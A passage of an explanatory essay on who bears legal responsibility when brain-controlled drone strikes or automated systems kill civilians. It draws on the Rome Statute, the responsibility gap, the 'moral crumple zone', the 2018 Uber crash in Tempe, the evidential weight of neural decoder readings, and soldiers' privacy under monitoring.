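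Monitoring could also increase a commander's responsibility. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that live data from soldiers' brains might reveal an impending violation, and that a commander with access to the data might then meet the "should have known" standard. This argument depends on what the data reveal, because a reading of overload warns of a mistake and Article 28 concerns crimes. The argument is stronger for a future device that lets commanders stimulate a soldier's brain. Lubell and Al-Khateeb compare this to a direct order and think it could reduce the soldier's guilt.

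The Court can try only people, not the company that made the drone. An engineer who provides the means for a crime can be guilty of assisting it, but only if the engineer acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. White cites the suppliers of Zyklon B, whom a court convicted after the Second World War because they knew that others were using the gas to kill people. Someone who sells a decoder with a known error rate is in a very different position. The family could sue the company, but American courts often protect contractors who follow government-approved specifications and warn of known dangers.

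A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and the conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it. Nobody has to prove that any individual is guilty, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute expressly provides that its rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states. A failure to take feasible precautions is a breach, though a civilian death is not always one. The workload readings are most useful for a claim against the state, because the system measured overload for ten minutes and nobody slowed the drones or sent help.

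Families seeking compensation can rarely sue a foreign state and usually depend on their own government to press the claim. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, nobody stood trial, but the United States eventually agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

### A wider doctrine of command responsibility

White foresaw that weapons controlled by brain activity could leave nobody to punish. He drew on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and note when they decided to. Brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported deciding only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought they could still veto the movement in the remaining time. A weapon that fired on the early brain activity would take away that veto. Researchers disagree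 about what the experiments mean for free will, but White's legal point holds either way, because the soldier could not stop the shot.

White argues that if courts could not convict the operators of such weapons, operators would have less reason to avoid risks to civilians, and states would have a reason to build more of the weapons. He proposes extending command responsibility to people who approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes. This would include senior civilian developers and officers with access to secret data on its accuracy. The best argument for the proposal is that these people know how often the weapon fails, while the operator probably does not. White also thinks the threat of prosecution would encourage engineers to make weapons more predictable.

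Existing law does not extend that far. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy and requires them to interpret ambiguities in favour of the accused, so states would have to agree on new rules. Command responsibility is also an awkward basis for those rules, because an engineer does not command the operator and the operator may have committed no crime. A separate offence of recklessly fielding an indiscriminate weapon would avoid both problems.

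It would still have to be fair. A war crimes conviction is a heavy punishment for creating an "unreasonable risk", which can amount to ordinary negligence. White himself warns against stigmatising people unfairly. Fear of prosecution could also deter engineers from working on weapons that would be more accurate than current ones. And if guilt depended on having seen the accuracy data, officials might avoid ordering the tests. A legal duty to test would deal with that problem if there were a penalty for ignoring it.

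### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes serious harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines whose behavior their makers cannot predict. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar "accountability gap", in which an autonomous weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, and no human is responsible because no human chose it. This is one reason they want operators to make informed, conscious decisions.

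The van strike leaves a gap in criminal law, though the state may still owe compensation and the commander may lose their command. Not every wrongful death in war is a crime, since people make honest mistakes with any weapon. The gap is more troubling if an armed force chooses to create it, for example by giving an operator five seconds to object and then counting the lack of an objection as supervision.

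The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human closest to an accident takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the pilots' errors received more attention than how automation had shaped their work.

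White similarly argues that a bad strike with a brain-controlled weapon might come from the targeting software, a faulty sensor or a peculiarity of the operator's brain. But if blame is based on closeness to the event, it falls mainly on the operator, who is the last person in the sequence leading to the strike.

Operator monitoring could add to this problem because it collects much of its evidence about one person. Investigators of the van strike would have readings of the operator's brain throughout the mission. They would probably have nothing similar for the commander who chose the five-second limit or the engineer who set the decoder's threshold.

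### Cabin video and the Tempe crash

A civilian case shows how monitoring records can serve as evidence. On 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident investigators' report, describes several failures by Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, with 1.2 seconds left, it was designed to rely on Vasquez to act rather than use emergency braking. Volvo's emergency braking system was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations,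 that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Uber had also installed a camera facing the driver. Investigators combined its video with other records, each of which left something uncertain.

| Record | What investigators learned | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin video | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds | What she was looking at, because the camera could not see the bottom of the console |
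| Log of the car's tablet | She did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes | Whether she was reading it |
| Streaming records | Her account played a television show throughout the trip | Whether she was watching or only listening |
| Road video | Herzberg became visible about two seconds before the impact | How much earlier a person could have seen her, because the road was brighter than it looked on video |

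The cabin video contradicted Vasquez's account. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet, but the video showed her placing a phone in the console before the drive. Sperling (2018) reports that police matched the video with records from Hulu, which had been streaming the talent show *The Voice*, and that Vasquez appeared to smirk or laugh at times while looking down. Her gaze alone would have been weaker evidence, since someone reading the tablet might also have looked down.

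The road video could have misled a court in the operator's favour. In a later test, a police officer driving towards a colleague with a bicycle could see the colleague from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at 45 miles an hour. But the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and looking for a pedestrian, so the test probably overstates how early a driver on a routine trip would have noticed one. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

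In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley) reports that the prosecutor's letter recommended an expert analysis of the collision video to establish what the driver "would or should have seen". Prosecutors later charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist. The video helped build the case, but because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much it proved.

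The same camera might have prevented the crash if someone had reviewed its recordings earlier. Uber could review them but rarely did. Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never watched her recordings, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, then fired nine and retrained the others. It had also removed the second operator from each car. Five days before Herzberg's death, a manager in Uber's truck division urged executives to bring back the second operator.

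The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Visual Expert, a site that comments on such investigations, objects that this finding contradicts the agency's own analysis of how poorly people supervise automation. The objection has some merit, because Uber knew that its operators were getting distracted. But Vasquez had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and probably enough time, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. The term would fit the operator in the van case better, because that operator had much less control.

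### What a brain record adds

Gielas argues that continuous records of stress and workload could help distinguish genuine mistakes from intentional misconduct. A soldier who says he was overwhelmed could point to readings that support him. The Uber programme offers some support for keeping records, since people do not always remember their own lapses. One operator in Pittsburgh reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light. He had forgotten that he was still typing as the car drove on, and saw this only when managers showed him the video.

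Anyone can watch a video of someone's eyes, but an error-related potential reaches a court only as a decoder's estimate. Suppose investigators think at first that there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator recognised the van as civilian. Suppose also that the decoder reports an error in 80 per cent of cases in which an operator recognises one, and in 20 per cent of cases in which the operator does not. The report of an error then changes the estimate to:

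chance of recognition = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

The evidence triples the probability that the operator recognised something, but that probability is still below 50 per cent. If investigators had started at 50 per cent, the same reading would have raised it to 80. The result therefore depends heavily on what they believed before they opened the log. If engineers measured these rates on rested volunteers, they may also not apply to an exhausted operator.

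Even a genuine brain response would not establish knowledge under Article 30, because surprise alone can produce one. The person must have been aware of a fact, such as that there were civilians in the van. The timing also helps the defence, because the response came 300 milliseconds before the release and pressing a button takes about half a second. If the prosecution proved that the operator recognised the mistake at that moment, the same evidence would show that the operator had too little time to cancel.

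The legal scholar Stephen Morse, whom White quotes, doubts that neuroscience will change criminal law much, partly because courts almost never have brain data from the moment of the crime. White replies that brain-controlled weapons would probably supply that data. He is right about the timing, but a recording from that moment can still be ambiguous.

The ten minutes of high workload are better evidence than the last 300 milliseconds, which are the weakest part of the log. They cover a longer period, and investigators can compare them with the number of drones and alerts the operator was handling. They are also mainly evidence about working conditions, for which the commander and the state are responsible. An investigator who concentrated on the last 300 milliseconds would be using weak evidence against the operator, who had the least control over what happened.

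Who holds the log also matters. In Tempe, police warned Uber's staff on the night of the crash that altering the recordings would be a crime, and they had the camera's memory card before dawn. After a drone strike, the armed force usually keeps the data, investigates itself and decides what to publish. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the Minab school. A force could release records of high workload to excuse a strike, or withhold them to hide that it had given one person too many drones.

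Partial disclosure can mislead a court even when everyone acts in good faith. A court that saw only the label "error" could not tell how close the score was to the threshold, when technicians last calibrated the decoder, or how often it had given the same label during uneventful shifts. If the decoder had reported 40 errors in one such shift, one more before the strike would be weak evidence. An independent body should therefore receive a sealed copy of the raw signal, the software version and the operator's earlier recordings as soon as a strike comes under investigation.

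The accused may also want to keep the data out of court. The Rome Statute protects defendants from having to testify or confess guilt, and White thinks this probably lets them refuse to provide incriminating brain data. American law is less clear. The Supreme Court has allowed police to take blood from a driver without consent, but it has required courts to weigh more serious intrusions into the body against the public interest. A right to refuse may do little for a soldier whose unit recorded the data during normal duty, because prosecutors would not need to ask the soldier for anything.

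### Soldiers' privacy, consent and careers

A record kept for rare investigations would also cover thousands of hours in which nothing went wrong. Gielas warns that continuous monitoring could expose soldiers' emotions and intentions, which rights to privacy and bodily integrity have traditionally protected. She calls for careful consent procedures and working legal safeguards. In January 2026, Sternstein reported that scientists worry AI may become able to monitor a service member's mental state or inner dialogue before anyone can protect the data from misuse. The fatigue-tracking headphones that the Air Force is studying are far from able to read inner dialogue, but misuse of even a crude fatigue score could damage a pilot's career.

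Consent means little if the person asking can give orders. A pilot may agree to wear a sensor because the officer who requests it also writes the pilot's evaluations. In a research study, it would help to have a doctor outside the chain of command ask and to keep refusals confidential, but this would not work for equipment that everyone in the unit has to wear. It would be more honest to call that monitoring compulsory, as armed forces do with drug tests, and to restrict by law what anyone may do with the results.

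Civilian standards are getting stricter. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity and calls for explicit consent. The recommendation is not binding, and an armed force can argue that a tired drone operator, unlike a tired office worker, endangers other people. That is a good argument for checking whether operators are fit for duty on a given day, but not for keeping the readings for years.

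No clear public evidence shows that the US armed forces use brain data to discipline or promote people, and the science would not support doing so. The Army's HIVE project found differences between people that mean a ranking based on brain rhythms would penalise some soldiers for performing well, and one based on workload could penalise the most careful operators.

Using the data for discipline could also make it less useful for safety. Operators who expected a stressful shift to count against them would have a reason to loosen a sensor or avoid difficult missions. An Uber supervisor told Wired that the company did not check operators in real time because it did not want them to feel spied on. As a result, nobody noticed operators using their phones. A middle option is a system that alerts a supervisor when an operator is overloaded but does not store the reading in a personnel file.

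American accident law offers a partial model. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and a statute bars parties from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. An armed force could use live readings to relieve tired operators, delete routine recordings after a few weeks, and seal the recordings of any strike under investigation. Prosecutors would need a judge's permission to open the sealed recordings. Operators should have access to their own recordings for their defence, even if the readings embarrass the commander who kept the operators on duty.
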